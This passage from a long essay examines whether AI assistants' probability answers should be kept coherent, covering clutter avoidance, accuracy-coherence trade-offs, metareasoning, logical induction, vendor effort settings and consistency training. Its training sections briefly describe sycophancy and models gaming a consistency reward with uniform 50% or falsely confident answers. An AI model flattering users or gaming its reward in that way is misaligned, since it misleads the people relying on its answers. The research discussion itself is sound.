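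The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that much of this work is not worth doing even when it is possible. Any belief has infinitely many logical consequences. For example, if the shipment will arrive by Friday, then it will arrive by Friday or Paris is in Spain. Harman's principle of clutter avoidance is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because attention and memory are limited and trivial beliefs use them up. *In Defense of Clutter* (Lota and coauthors, 2022) quotes this principle before criticising it.

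Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, extends the point to consistency and coherent probabilities. Logic and probability theory describe which sets of beliefs fit together, but showing what anyone should believe takes a further argument. Harman (1984) held that even the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. A person who finds a conflict may not know which belief to give up, and could reasonably keep both for now instead of spending time resolving it.

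The principle explains why an assistant can reasonably leave most implications uncomputed. After giving a 70% chance that the shipment will arrive by Friday, the assistant gains nothing by computing and storing a thousand related probabilities that nobody will request. But Harman also thought that people should form beliefs on questions that interest them and avoid beliefs they recognise as inconsistent. The colleague in the shipment example asked about missing Friday, so the 45% answer isn't clutter. The principle justifies not preparing that answer in advance, but it doesn't justify keeping both figures once the conflict is known. How hard to look for such conflicts is a separate question.

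In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) criticises Harman for repeatedly finding one of two ways of revising beliefs too hard and concluding that the other must be the rational one. Full coherence is too hard for any assistant, but concluding that an assistant should therefore answer every question separately would be the same mistake, because a developer has many choices in between.

### What incoherence has cost people

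The theorems show how incoherent beliefs or preferences could harm someone. Arkes and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether they actually do. In 107 articles on money pumps, they found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences. About 200 publications dealt with people whose choice between two options changed when a third appeared, and none showed that this harmed them.

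They found more evidence on preference reversals. Suppose someone would choose lottery A over lottery B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell this person B for $5, take it back in exchange for A, then buy A back for $3 and keep $2. The search found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In one, by Cherry and colleagues, the rate of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In a group that Chu and Chu studied, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In a third experiment, the reversals continued at the same low rate, but the average loss from each fell by 39%.

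Worried that they had missed something, Arkes and colleagues wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers on judgment and decision making. They received ten suggestions and judged only one worth a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either alone, but the bets were hypothetical and nobody traded against them. Arkes and colleagues caution that most researchers had never looked for harm from incoherence, and that those who looked and found none may have struggled to publish.

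In any case, the results may not carry over to an AI system. The people in these experiments stopped reversing their preferences because they noticed that they were losing money. A model that loses a bet in one session has no record of it in the next, unless it has a memory or its developer retrains it. People also rarely meet a trader who knows all their preferences, whereas anyone can question a public assistant repeatedly to find a conflict. The firm in the shipment example can lose money even without an opponent, because its own employees act on conflicting figures.

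### Good rules with inconsistent results

Arkes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that sensible behaviour sometimes requires inconsistency. Their simplest example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding a second apple changes the guest's choice from nothing to an apple, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, even though the guest follows one sensible rule throughout. Another example is a model of an animal foraging in winter. When the animal's energy reserves are moderate, the choices that best protect it from starvation and predators are circular, so it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

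Conflicting goals can have a similar effect. Arkes and colleagues describe a Virginia doctor, Merenstein, who explained the harms and benefits of a prostate cancer test to a patient, an approach the evidence supported. The patient declined the test and later died of the disease, and a court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every male patient, which reduced the risk of lawsuits but went against his own view of good medicine.

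These cases are persuasive about choices, but less so about probabilities. The guest's behaviour stops looking odd once we describe one option as "taking the last apple". But if two forecasts rest on the same evidence, we can't reconcile a 70% chance of arriving by Friday with a 45% chance of arriving later by describing them differently. An assistant may have good reasons to advise two users differently, but those reasons don't justify giving them incompatible forecasts.

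Arkes and colleagues still value coherence where it serves some other goal, and their example from the courts is close to the situation of an assistant with many users. In an experiment with two realistic rape cases, legal professionals and law students read DNA evidence in one of two mathematically equivalent forms. Of those given conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% and 33% of those given counts of people. Two defendants with the same evidence against them could therefore receive different verdicts because their expert witnesses phrased it differently. An assistant that helps to assess loans or benefit claims could be unfair in the same way, even if each answer seemed reasonable by itself.

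### Thorstad's trade-off between accuracy and coherence

If coherence cost only time, a patient user could always have both coherence and accuracy. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that agents with limited resources often have to give up some of one for the other. The argument has four steps:

1. Such agents choose methods of thinking, not individual beliefs, so we should compare methods by how accurate and how coherent their results tend to be.
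2. Up to a point, agents become more accurate by using a variety of methods, or more complex ones that decide case by case how much information and effort to use.
3. Variety and complexity both create new ways for answers to conflict, because the agent may treat the same matter differently on different occasions.
4. With the same resources, the agent can often prevent these conflicts only by returning to fewer or simpler methods, which makes it less accurate.

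Thorstad's first example is a person buying a car, who cares most about price and then about safety. Car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. Always buying the cheapest car never leads to circular preferences, but it would mean choosing a dangerous car to save a dollar. A better rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and then looks at safety. With this rule the buyer prefers A to B and B to C, since the prices are close and the first car of each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A. The better rule therefore makes the buyer's preferences circular, and so incoherent.

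Another of Thorstad's examples resembles a system that a developer might well build. You buy cereal every week for your Aunt Edna. The first time, you think hard about which brand she would like. After that you rely on memory until enough time has passed that you think hard again. Her brand has meanwhile been shrinking and getting more expensive, so this time you decide she would prefer the other brand. This conflicts with last week's judgment, though nothing has changed since then. You could avoid the conflict by applying one crude rule every week, but you would keep buying the worse cereal. An assistant that reasons carefully about a common question, stores the answer and refreshes it once a month would behave the same way. So would a service that sends easy questions to a small, fast model and hard ones to a larger model, if linked questions went to different models.

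Thorstad accepts the accuracy dominance theorem, which says that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens. But the theorem compares finished sets of answers and leaves out the work of producing them, so it doesn't rule out fast answers that may conflict. Reconciling the shipment forecasts of 70% and 45% lowers their total squared error by about 0.011. Suppose the assistant instead spends those few seconds reading the carrier's tracking page, which justifies raising the first forecast to 90%. The expected squared error on that forecast falls from 0.13 to 0.09, more than three times the gain from reconciling. The forecasts are now more accurate but less coherent, since they add up to 135% instead of 115%.

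Defenders of coherence can answer that the assistant should do both. Reconciling 90% and 45% would reduce the total error by a further 0.061, whatever happens to the shipment. But a solver that treated the two forecasts equally would lower the well-researched 90% to 72.5%, making the buyer's answer worse on average. To do better, the assistant has to find the colleague's question and apply what it learned from the tracking page, so it still faces the trade-off whenever its budget is too small for that extra work.

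Thorstad's examples show how the trade-off arises, but how often it occurs is an empirical question they can't settle. He claims only that it occurs often. In support, he notes that researchers find fewer kinds of incoherence in animals than in humans, and have credibly documented none in plants. That fits the idea that complex thinking creates opportunities for conflict, though plants can't answer questions at all. Thorstad finds the difficulty facing defenders of coherence clearer than their most promising response to it. They must either explain why coherence always matters more than accuracy or say how much accuracy a given gain in coherence is worth.

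### Small worlds and large ones

Gigerenzer, who wrote *How Bad Is Incoherence?* with two other psychologists, has another reason to doubt that coherence is a general standard. He thinks its axioms apply only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as a lottery, where the decision maker knows every option, every possible outcome and how likely each one is. Savage thought that even planning a picnic by his theory was beyond human power. In a large world, where surprises are possible, Gigerenzer recommends simple rules that suit the environment and judges them by how well they work.

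Some evidence suggests that such rules lose little accuracy. One of them compares two options on the most important clue, moves to the next clue only if there is a tie, and ignores the rest. Arkes and colleagues report a study of 51 environments in which 90 to 97% of comparisons met conditions under which this rule makes the same prediction as weighing all the clues together. When people have to learn the weights from a small sample, the simple rule is often more accurate. This is good evidence that a fast method can be accurate, but it doesn't show that conflicts between its answers are harmless.

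The claim about small worlds also doesn't seem to hold for simple logical links. The shipment will either arrive by Friday or not, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% however surprising the cause of a delay. Gigerenzer's point is stronger when an assistant builds its answer from a list of possibilities. Suppose it puts the chance of delay at 5% from storms, 3% from strikes and 7% from customs, and concludes that the total can't exceed 15%. These figures are consistent, but if the carrier has been late with 30% of past shipments, a quick estimate from that record is probably better because the record includes causes the assistant didn't think to list. Still, an assistant that compares the two estimates might notice that its list is incomplete.

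### What speed is worth

A developer deciding how long an assistant should work on an answer needs to weigh the likely improvement against the harm from the delay. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which dates from 1987, proposed that reasoning systems make this comparison themselves. Such a system would need information about how quickly its methods improve an answer and what the user stands to gain or lose. It would stop when further computation was worth less than acting on its partial result.

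Waiting can cost more than computing, as in this invented example. Suppose a buyer's time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and reconciling an answer takes six extra seconds and one cent of computation. Suppose also that reconciling changes one decision in 400 and saves $20 when it does. The check is then worth five cents per question but costs seven, including six for the buyer's time. If the firm ran the same check overnight, with nobody waiting, it would cost one cent and be well worth running. If each changed decision saved $2,000, the check would be worth $5 per question, and waiting would be worthwhile.

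Delay also adds up when software calls a model many times in sequence. An agent that makes 200 calls of four seconds each finishes in a little over 13 minutes. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2 times as long for parallel passes on one processor. If every call slowed by that much, the job would take 20 to 27 minutes. A late answer can also be useless, for example if the backup supplier's offer expires before the answer arrives.

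But the person who waits is not always the one who benefits. When the assistant delays its reply to the buyer to check that it agrees with its answer to a colleague, the colleague may benefit most. A developer who sets response times by watching whether users give up will notice the buyer's impatience, but not the money the firm loses when two employees plan around different forecasts.

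## The case for checking only when it pays

An assistant could run a check when the expected benefit exceeds the cost and answer at once otherwise, so a developer doesn't have to choose one policy for every question. In the buyer's case, the same six-second check wasn't worth the wait when each changed decision saved $20, but was well worth it when each saved $2,000.

This idea is much older than language models. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1991 book by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, built on work by the statistician I. J. Good. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971. An agent with "type I" rationality picks the action with the highest expected utility, however much thinking that takes, while an agent with "type II" rationality also takes into account the time and computation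 it spends thinking. Good discussed chess programs as one application, where a player who spends too long on one move has less time for the rest.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald turned Good's idea into a calculation, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies to language models. A driver avoiding an obstacle has to react at once, while someone choosing a retirement investment should think slowly. In both cases, the value of a computation is

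E[U(choice after computing) − U(choice before computing)] − cost of the time taken,

where U is the utility of a choice and E is the average over what the computation might reveal.

Suppose the buyer's backup supplier costs $1,000, and a late shipment costs $3,000 if there is no backup. At a 70% chance of arrival by Friday, the expected cost of going without a backup is $900, so the buyer declines it. If the assistant reconciles its answers and gives 62.5% instead, the expected cost is $1,125 and the buyer pays for the backup. If the second forecast is better, the computation was worth $125, minus the cost of the wait.

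The check helped the buyer, even though it raised the apparent cost of the best option from $900 to $1,000. The $900 was a mistake, so the calculation uses the later estimate for both choices. By that estimate, the buyer paid $1,000 to avoid an expected cost of $1,125.

If the backup cost $2,000, the buyer would decline it under either forecast, so the check would be worth nothing. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of the book, lists this as one of two cases in which computing is not worthwhile. In the other, the computation could improve the choice, but not by enough to justify the time it takes.

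### A rule for checking

The assistant has to decide whether to check before it knows what it will find. A rough rule is to check when

q × r × L > D.

Here q is the chance of finding a conflict that could change what somebody does. L is the loss if that person decides wrongly, and D is the loss from the delay, including any charge for computation. The net chance that the repair helps is r. If repairs turn a bad decision into a good one in 30% of such conflicts and do the reverse in 10%, r is 0.2.

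Suppose, using invented figures, that q is 0.05, r is 0.2 and the delay costs $0.10. If $200 is at stake, the expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.2 × $200, or $2.00, so the assistant should check. If $0.50 is at stake, the expected gain is half a cent, so it should answer immediately. The expected gain equals the cost of the delay when $10 is at stake.

L should be the total amount at stake for everyone who relies on the answer. If 50 employees each have $0.50 at stake on the same forecast, L is $25 and the check is worthwhile, though no single employee would choose to wait for it.

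High stakes alone don't justify a check, because r can be negative. When a solver moved both of Joshua's answers about the coin to 0.5, one of the two colleagues switched to the worse option and nobody gained. If a repair method worsens more decisions than it improves, higher stakes make it more harmful. Having the model go back to the evidence may give a higher r than running a solver, but it takes longer, so a developer should apply the rule to each method separately.

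The rule can also go wrong because it values each check separately. Suppose the buyer would change suppliers only if two further forecasts both pointed to a delay. Neither forecast alone can change the decision, so the rule values each at zero, even though the two together could be worth a lot.

### The cost of deciding whether to check

Estimating q, r and L takes time, and so does deciding whether to estimate them. This could lead to an endless regress, but even the first step can be a practical problem. Under the same invented figures, suppose one question in 100 has $200 at stake and the rest have $0.50. Checking every question costs 10 cents per question and gains about 2.5 cents on average. Checking only the $200 questions yields a net gain of 1.9 cents per question, averaged over all questions. So if finding out what is at stake costs more than 1.9 cents per question, the developer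 does better never to check.

Selective checking must therefore use very little computation to choose which answers to check. The developer could make that choice in advance, for example by having the assistant always check forecasts in purchasing software and never check film recommendations. Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality supports this approach. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better. The comparison covers everything the program does, including any time it spends deciding what to compute, so the program doesn't need another layer of deliberation. Finding such a program is generally hard, but the designer only has to do it once, not for every question.

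Russell and Subramanian also suspected, but did not prove, that programs designed to be perfectly rational given unlimited time are poor starting points for this search. If they are right, an assistant that is built to make all its answers agree but is stopped at a deadline may do worse than one designed for the deadline from the start.

Another difficulty is that q is a probability about the result of a computation that nobody has run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that probabilities estimated with limited computation can't be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws takes computation. Russell and Wefald had earlier written that such estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". An assistant that uses the rule will probably have somewhat incoherent estimates of where its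 answers are incoherent. It would help to have a standard for good probabilities that a reasoner short of time could meet.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a standard. It starts with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from anything. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it. A bookie who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who is unsure. Full coherence therefore requires knowing every logical fact.

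Their weaker standard also treats probabilities as prices, but in a daily market. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at the stated prices, and each share is worth $1 if its claim is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes proven claims. For instance, on day n it could publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner faces traders, which are strategies that turn the date and the history of prices into orders. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that can produce their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Their orders must also change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise, no price would be stable for a claim like "my price today is below 50 cents", which is worth a dollar if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

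A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can lose but no limit to how much it can gain. These losses and gains are measured by valuing its holdings, on every day, in each situation that the proofs published by then leave open. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day ten, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. This trader exploits the market, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody ever proves. If deduction establishes that at least one of two claims is true, ten shares in each are worth at least $10 together, even if nobody can tell which is true. A trader who can keep buying them at 20 and 30 cents a share pays $5 each time,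 for a profit of at least $5.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction, and that its prices have several useful properties:

- The price of each claim eventually settles. If it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The prices it settles on are coherent. In the stock forecasts, "A or B" cost about three cents more than A and B together. If a gap like that never closed, a trader could collect three cents a day.
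- The reasoner learns patterns before it can prove them. If a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect this of each new run, long before the run finishes.
- When the reasoner can't predict something, it learns the right frequency. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it gives about 10% to each possible digit.

Full coherence comes only in the limit because new consequences keep turning up, and most are still unproven on any given day. The criterion also allows mistakes as long as no efficient trader can profit from them forever. If a logical inductor's prices on the first million days are replaced with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor. So an assistant could meet the standard and still give the shipment a 70% chance of arriving by Friday and a 45% chance of not arriving by then.

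The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it takes more traders into account, combines them into a single trader, and looks for prices at which that trader would make no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. Selective checking requires making that choice. *ARCHES* also criticizes the theory for giving no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

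The criterion suggests which conflicts to look for first, though this is an inference and not one of the theorems. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 115%, an efficient trader can find the conflict and exploit it every day. A conflict among a hundred forecasts that only an enormous search would reveal is a much smaller defect by this standard, and an assistant that lacks the computation to find it has little reason to try.

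### Learning from experience which checks pay

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, whereas *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes a series of decisions. For each decision, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are rules for which option to pick and what reward to expect. One might be "check whenever more than $10 is at stake, and expect a reward of 0.6".

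The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

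One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the promised reward from that bidder's budget and adds the reward it actually receives. Hypotheses that promise too much use up their budgets, but a small allowance gives them further chances.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the result with a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Over many such choices, their agent learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits better than chance. In the same way, an assistant could learn when to skip a check without estimating what the check would find.

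Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can determine how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, so their theory requires good choices only in the long run. The regress also remains, because the agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it considers, although the designer can make the extra factor grow as slowly as they like.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent meeting their rationality criterion can efficiently recognise an option that always guarantees a certain payoff, it earns at least that much on average in the long run. This protects it from losing money to a Dutch book indefinitely. But they leave open whether their criterion could be modified to imply coherence. An agent may therefore avoid lasting exploitation without having coherent probabilities, which weakens the betting argument for enforcing coherence everywhere.

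The theory fits an assistant badly in two ways. The agent in the theory has to observe its reward, but an assistant rarely learns whether the buyer needed the backup supplier. The agent also maximizes its reward only on the present decision, so it would ignore how its answer to the buyer harms a colleague who asks next week. A firm could correct both problems by recording outcomes and rewarding the assistant for its total effect on staff, but this takes more work than measuring how quickly users get replies.

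### How assistants ration effort in late 2026

Companies that sell assistants already vary how much computation they use for each question, mainly through effort settings, automatic switching between fast and slow models, and models that adjust the length of their own reasoning.

Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, lists five effort levels from low to max. The level affects all the text a model generates, including its reasoning and its instructions to other software. Even at low effort, a model still reasons about "sufficiently difficult problems", though less than at a higher level, so the level isn't a fixed budget. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability. Max costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain.

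Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that a higher effort level also makes Claude run more tests and double-check more of its work in the company's programming tool. Anthropic warns that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort when it has long instructions for working as an agent.

Within a level, Claude adjusts its reasoning to each request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model assesses how complex a request is and whether more thought is likely to help. It may answer a simple factual question at once, but it reasons longer about a multi-step maths problem. *Adaptive thinking*, the AWS guide to the same models, also says that the amount of reasoning depends on the complexity of each request.

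OpenAI offers developers similar settings. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same five levels, from low to max. For the older GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises using the higher levels when they produce a measured gain in quality.

OpenAI has moved part of the decision about how much ChatGPT thinks from software to users. When GPT-5.5 was current, ChatGPT had a router, a component that decides which model or mode will handle a request. According to OpenAI, it could switch users from the fast Instant mode to the slower Thinking mode for more complex tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 14 September that this switching would end for Plus and Pro subscribers, who now set the level themselves on a slider. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" does not change their level, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. Business customers still have a setting for automatic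 extra thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 has been able since October to begin its answer while it continues to reason or use tools, and then add what it finds. A user who can start reading straight away loses less by waiting for a check, but may act on the first part before a correction arrives.

### Is difficulty a good guide?

According to their makers, the automatic systems respond mostly to how difficult a request looks. This has an advantage over estimating q, r and L, because the model can estimate difficulty from the request itself with little extra computation. Difficulty is probably also related to q, because a model makes more mistakes on hard questions, and a mistake on one question can conflict with a correct answer to another.

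But the need for coherence depends largely on things outside the request. "Will the shipment arrive by Friday?" is short and looks easy. If several employees are planning around the answer, q might be 0.1 and L $500 (these figures are again invented). With r at 0.2, a check is worth $10. A competition mathematics problem may need an hour of reasoning, but if one person asks it for practice and nobody asks a linked question, q might be 0.001 and L $5. With the same r, checking the answer against others is worth a tenth of a cent. The long reasoning may still be worthwhile because it makes the answer more likely to be right.

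Giving harder questions more computation can even create conflicts, as Thorstad's argument about mixing methods implies. An assistant may quickly estimate the chance that a shipment arrives by Friday, then spend several minutes estimating the chance that it arrives by Friday despite a strike and a customs inspection. The second probability can't be higher than the first if both rest on the same evidence, but the longer reasoning may find a good reason for optimism that the fast answer missed, and so produce a higher estimate. Reasoning even longer about only the harder question would not remove the conflict.

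Letting users choose how much the assistant reasons solves a different part of the problem. The buyer knows better than the model whether $200 or 50 cents is at stake, and can move the slider accordingly. But however long the assistant reasons in the buyer's session, it can't check its answer against one it gave a colleague about the same shipment unless it has access to that answer.

Developers who follow the advice to measure the gain from higher effort could also miss the benefit, because most would test only whether each answer is right. A setting that made linked answers agree without making individual answers much more accurate would look like a waste of money in such a test. To find out whether higher effort improves coherence, they need to include linked questions and measure the conflicts between the answers.

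A better trigger for checking would combine the stakes with a record of linked questions. A firm's purchasing software could attach the shipment number to every forecast and start a check whenever someone asks about the same shipment again, however easy the question looks. The lookup would take almost no computation. A general assistant usually has no shipment number, and would first have to work out that "the Rotterdam order" and "Friday's delivery" are the same shipment.

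## The case for training coherence in, so that fast answers agree

Checking answers as they are given adds expense and delay to every question checked. A developer could instead pay once to train the model so that its quick answers already agree. In a hypothetical case where reconciling an answer costs one cent and an assistant gives ten million answers a day, reconciling them all would cost $100,000 a day. A $1 million training run would then pay for itself in ten days, even before counting the time users spend waiting. The developer would also no longer need a rule for choosing which answers to check.

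Training can also make answers agree across sessions. The buyer and the colleague who asked about the same shipment used the same model. If training had taught it to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%, their answers would have agreed even though neither session had access to the other. But this works only when both sessions have the same evidence. If the assistant reads the carrier's tracking page in only one session, even a perfectly trained model will give inconsistent forecasts.

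### Scoring answers together

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model to make good example answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that both methods score each answer alone. If the shipment arrives on time, a 45% forecast of missing Friday gets the same score whether the model told the buyer that the chance of on-time arrival was a consistent 55% or an inconsistent 70%.

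Some faults are therefore hard to detect during training. One is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions.

Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers as a group. The developer picks related inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and the model answers each one separately, giving y₁, …, yₙ. A function φ then scores the whole group, and training maximises its expected value,

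E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

which is the average over the answers the model might give. The function could be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. For probabilities of a claim and its negation, it could be minus the gap between their sum and 1, so 70% and 45% would score −0.15. Nobody needs to know whether the shipment arrived.

The proposal relies on consistency being easier to judge than truth. Pres and colleagues argue that a model can often tell whether two answers are consistent even when it would struggle to write a consistent pair, so developers could use models as judges. They also suggest that models trained on some consistency rules might learn to respect others, just as models trained on some instructions learn to follow new ones. They report no experiments of their own.

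### Empty solutions

A model can score well on consistency without being useful. If it answers 50% to everything, its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%, it gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, and it never rates arrival by Thursday as more probable than arrival by Friday. It would still fail some checks, since three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of 50%. Pres and colleagues warn more generally that a model may avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be helpful.

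Rewarding consistent yes-or-no answers can push a model towards false certainty. Suppose a model answers yes to a claim 60% of the time and, independently, no to its negation 60% of the time. Its two answers conflict in 48% of cases. If it always answered yes to the claim and no to the negation, its answers would never conflict, so the reward favours certainty even when the claim is false.

The remedy is to keep rewarding good individual answers while training for consistency. One version maximises L + λE[φ], where L is the ordinary training score, E[φ] is the expected consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Another trains for consistency at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

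Dragonevskiy tested such a remedy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Control runs trained the model only on facts, with a score for each answer. Other runs added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from the model's answers to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim asked as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one.

In the first experiment, the penalty cut the median profit from negations to 0.003 on claims the model had not trained on, compared with 0.331 in the control runs. But in two of the four penalised runs, the model's answers no longer tracked the truth, and it did no better than guessing on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found both kinds of empty solution: answers of 50% to everything, and confident answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

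The control runs support the diagnosis by Pres and colleagues. Training on separate facts raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 86%, but it also made the model less coherent, raising the profit from negations from 0.237 to 0.331.

A second experiment added a Brier score penalty on claims whose truth was known. Dragonevskiy later ran this penalty without the betting penalty to separate their effects.

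| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Before training | Facts only | Facts and Brier penalty | Facts, Brier and betting penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

With both penalties, accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% in the control runs, and eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The betting penalty was essential for agreement between formats, because the Brier penalty alone didn't improve it. Although the betting penalty needs no labels, the combined method does, because the Brier penalty requires known answers.

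The improvement carried over to some new material. In a second small model, Phi-3.5, training reduced the profit from a new wording of negation from 0.126 to 0.0052, though the model did better still on the wording it had practised. But all the claims came from templates, and nobody has shown that the gain extends to ordinary conversation. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed under the same settings. None of the four exploratory runs with adjusted settings collapsed, which suggests that developers would have to retune the method for each model.

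### The arbitrage profit as a penalty

Dragonevskiy's penalty covers only two simple kinds of link. Andrews proposes a more general penalty, the arbitrage profit over a list of events. A developer would write a list whose logical relations are known, such as rain in Boston, rain in New York, and rain in Boston but not New York. The model gives a probability for each, a linear program calculates the largest guaranteed profit, and training reduces that profit. This training doesn't need outcomes or human ratings.

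If a model reaches a profit of zero, its probabilities are coherent, so no test of those answers could find a conflict. Writing a separate rule for each kind of link wouldn't guarantee this, because the rules might miss a conflict that appears only when three or more answers are taken together.

The profit formula also shows how the penalty would change the model's answers. If the bettor's best stake on event i is bᵢ, slightly raising the model's probability for that event changes the profit at a rate of −bᵢ. Training therefore raises the probabilities of events the bettor buys and lowers those of events the bettor sells. In the stock example, the bettor bought A and B and sold "A or B" in equal amounts, so the penalty would push the probabilities of A and B up and that of "A or B" down, all equally hard.

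Like a solver's correction, the penalty doesn't depend on which answer was wrong, so it would raise both of Joshua's probabilities for the coin, even though one was correct. Andrews therefore treats it as an addition to other training signals, not a replacement.

Andrews recommends assigning the model one role for each list, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model playing two characters should give the same probabilities. But an assistant trained only to answer each list in a single role may still give conflicting answers to a buyer and a production manager who describe their jobs before asking about the same shipment. Andrews also suggests varying the wording and using a second model to look for lists that expose conflicts.

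Andrews has not tested the penalty, but Dragonevskiy tried something similar to the second model. A small network had to divide its bets among four sets that could yield a guaranteed profit and four decoys that couldn't, without being told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the profitable sets, up from about half. The language model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the exact calculation.

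Other training may improve coherence as a side effect. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for forecasts that matched outcomes reduced its arbitrage violations without targeting them, while Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed extra rewards for consistency when training forecasters. It makes sense that accuracy alone would improve coherence somewhat, since a forecaster who knew every outcome would be coherent. But Dragonevskiy's control runs had the opposite result, so a developer can't assume that more accurate answers will also agree better.

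### Training the first answer to match later ones

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied agreement between a model's successive answers to one question. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with all their earlier answers in view. A model's own guesses bring no new evidence about the world, so they shouldn't shift its probabilities in a predictable direction. If pₙ is its probability for an option after n answers, coherence in this sense requires

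E[pₙ₊ₖ | answers so far] = pₙ,

which mathematicians call the martingale property.

Llama violated this condition at first. On a common-sense question, its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting it with five answers it had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues do not fully know why the probabilities settle, but they suggest that a list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty.

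Answering repeatedly takes computation, so Kim and colleagues then trained the models to start with the probabilities they would otherwise reach a few answers later. The later probabilities were the training target, and the method needed no correct answers. Drift fell in both models on all three question sets.

The effect on answer quality was mixed. On the question set CommonsenseQA, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when it answered repeatedly without starting answers. With one starting answer, the trained version got back to 78%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.114, slightly worse than the 0.107 for asking directly. With five starting answers, the error fell to 0.067, but accuracy also fell by one percentage point.

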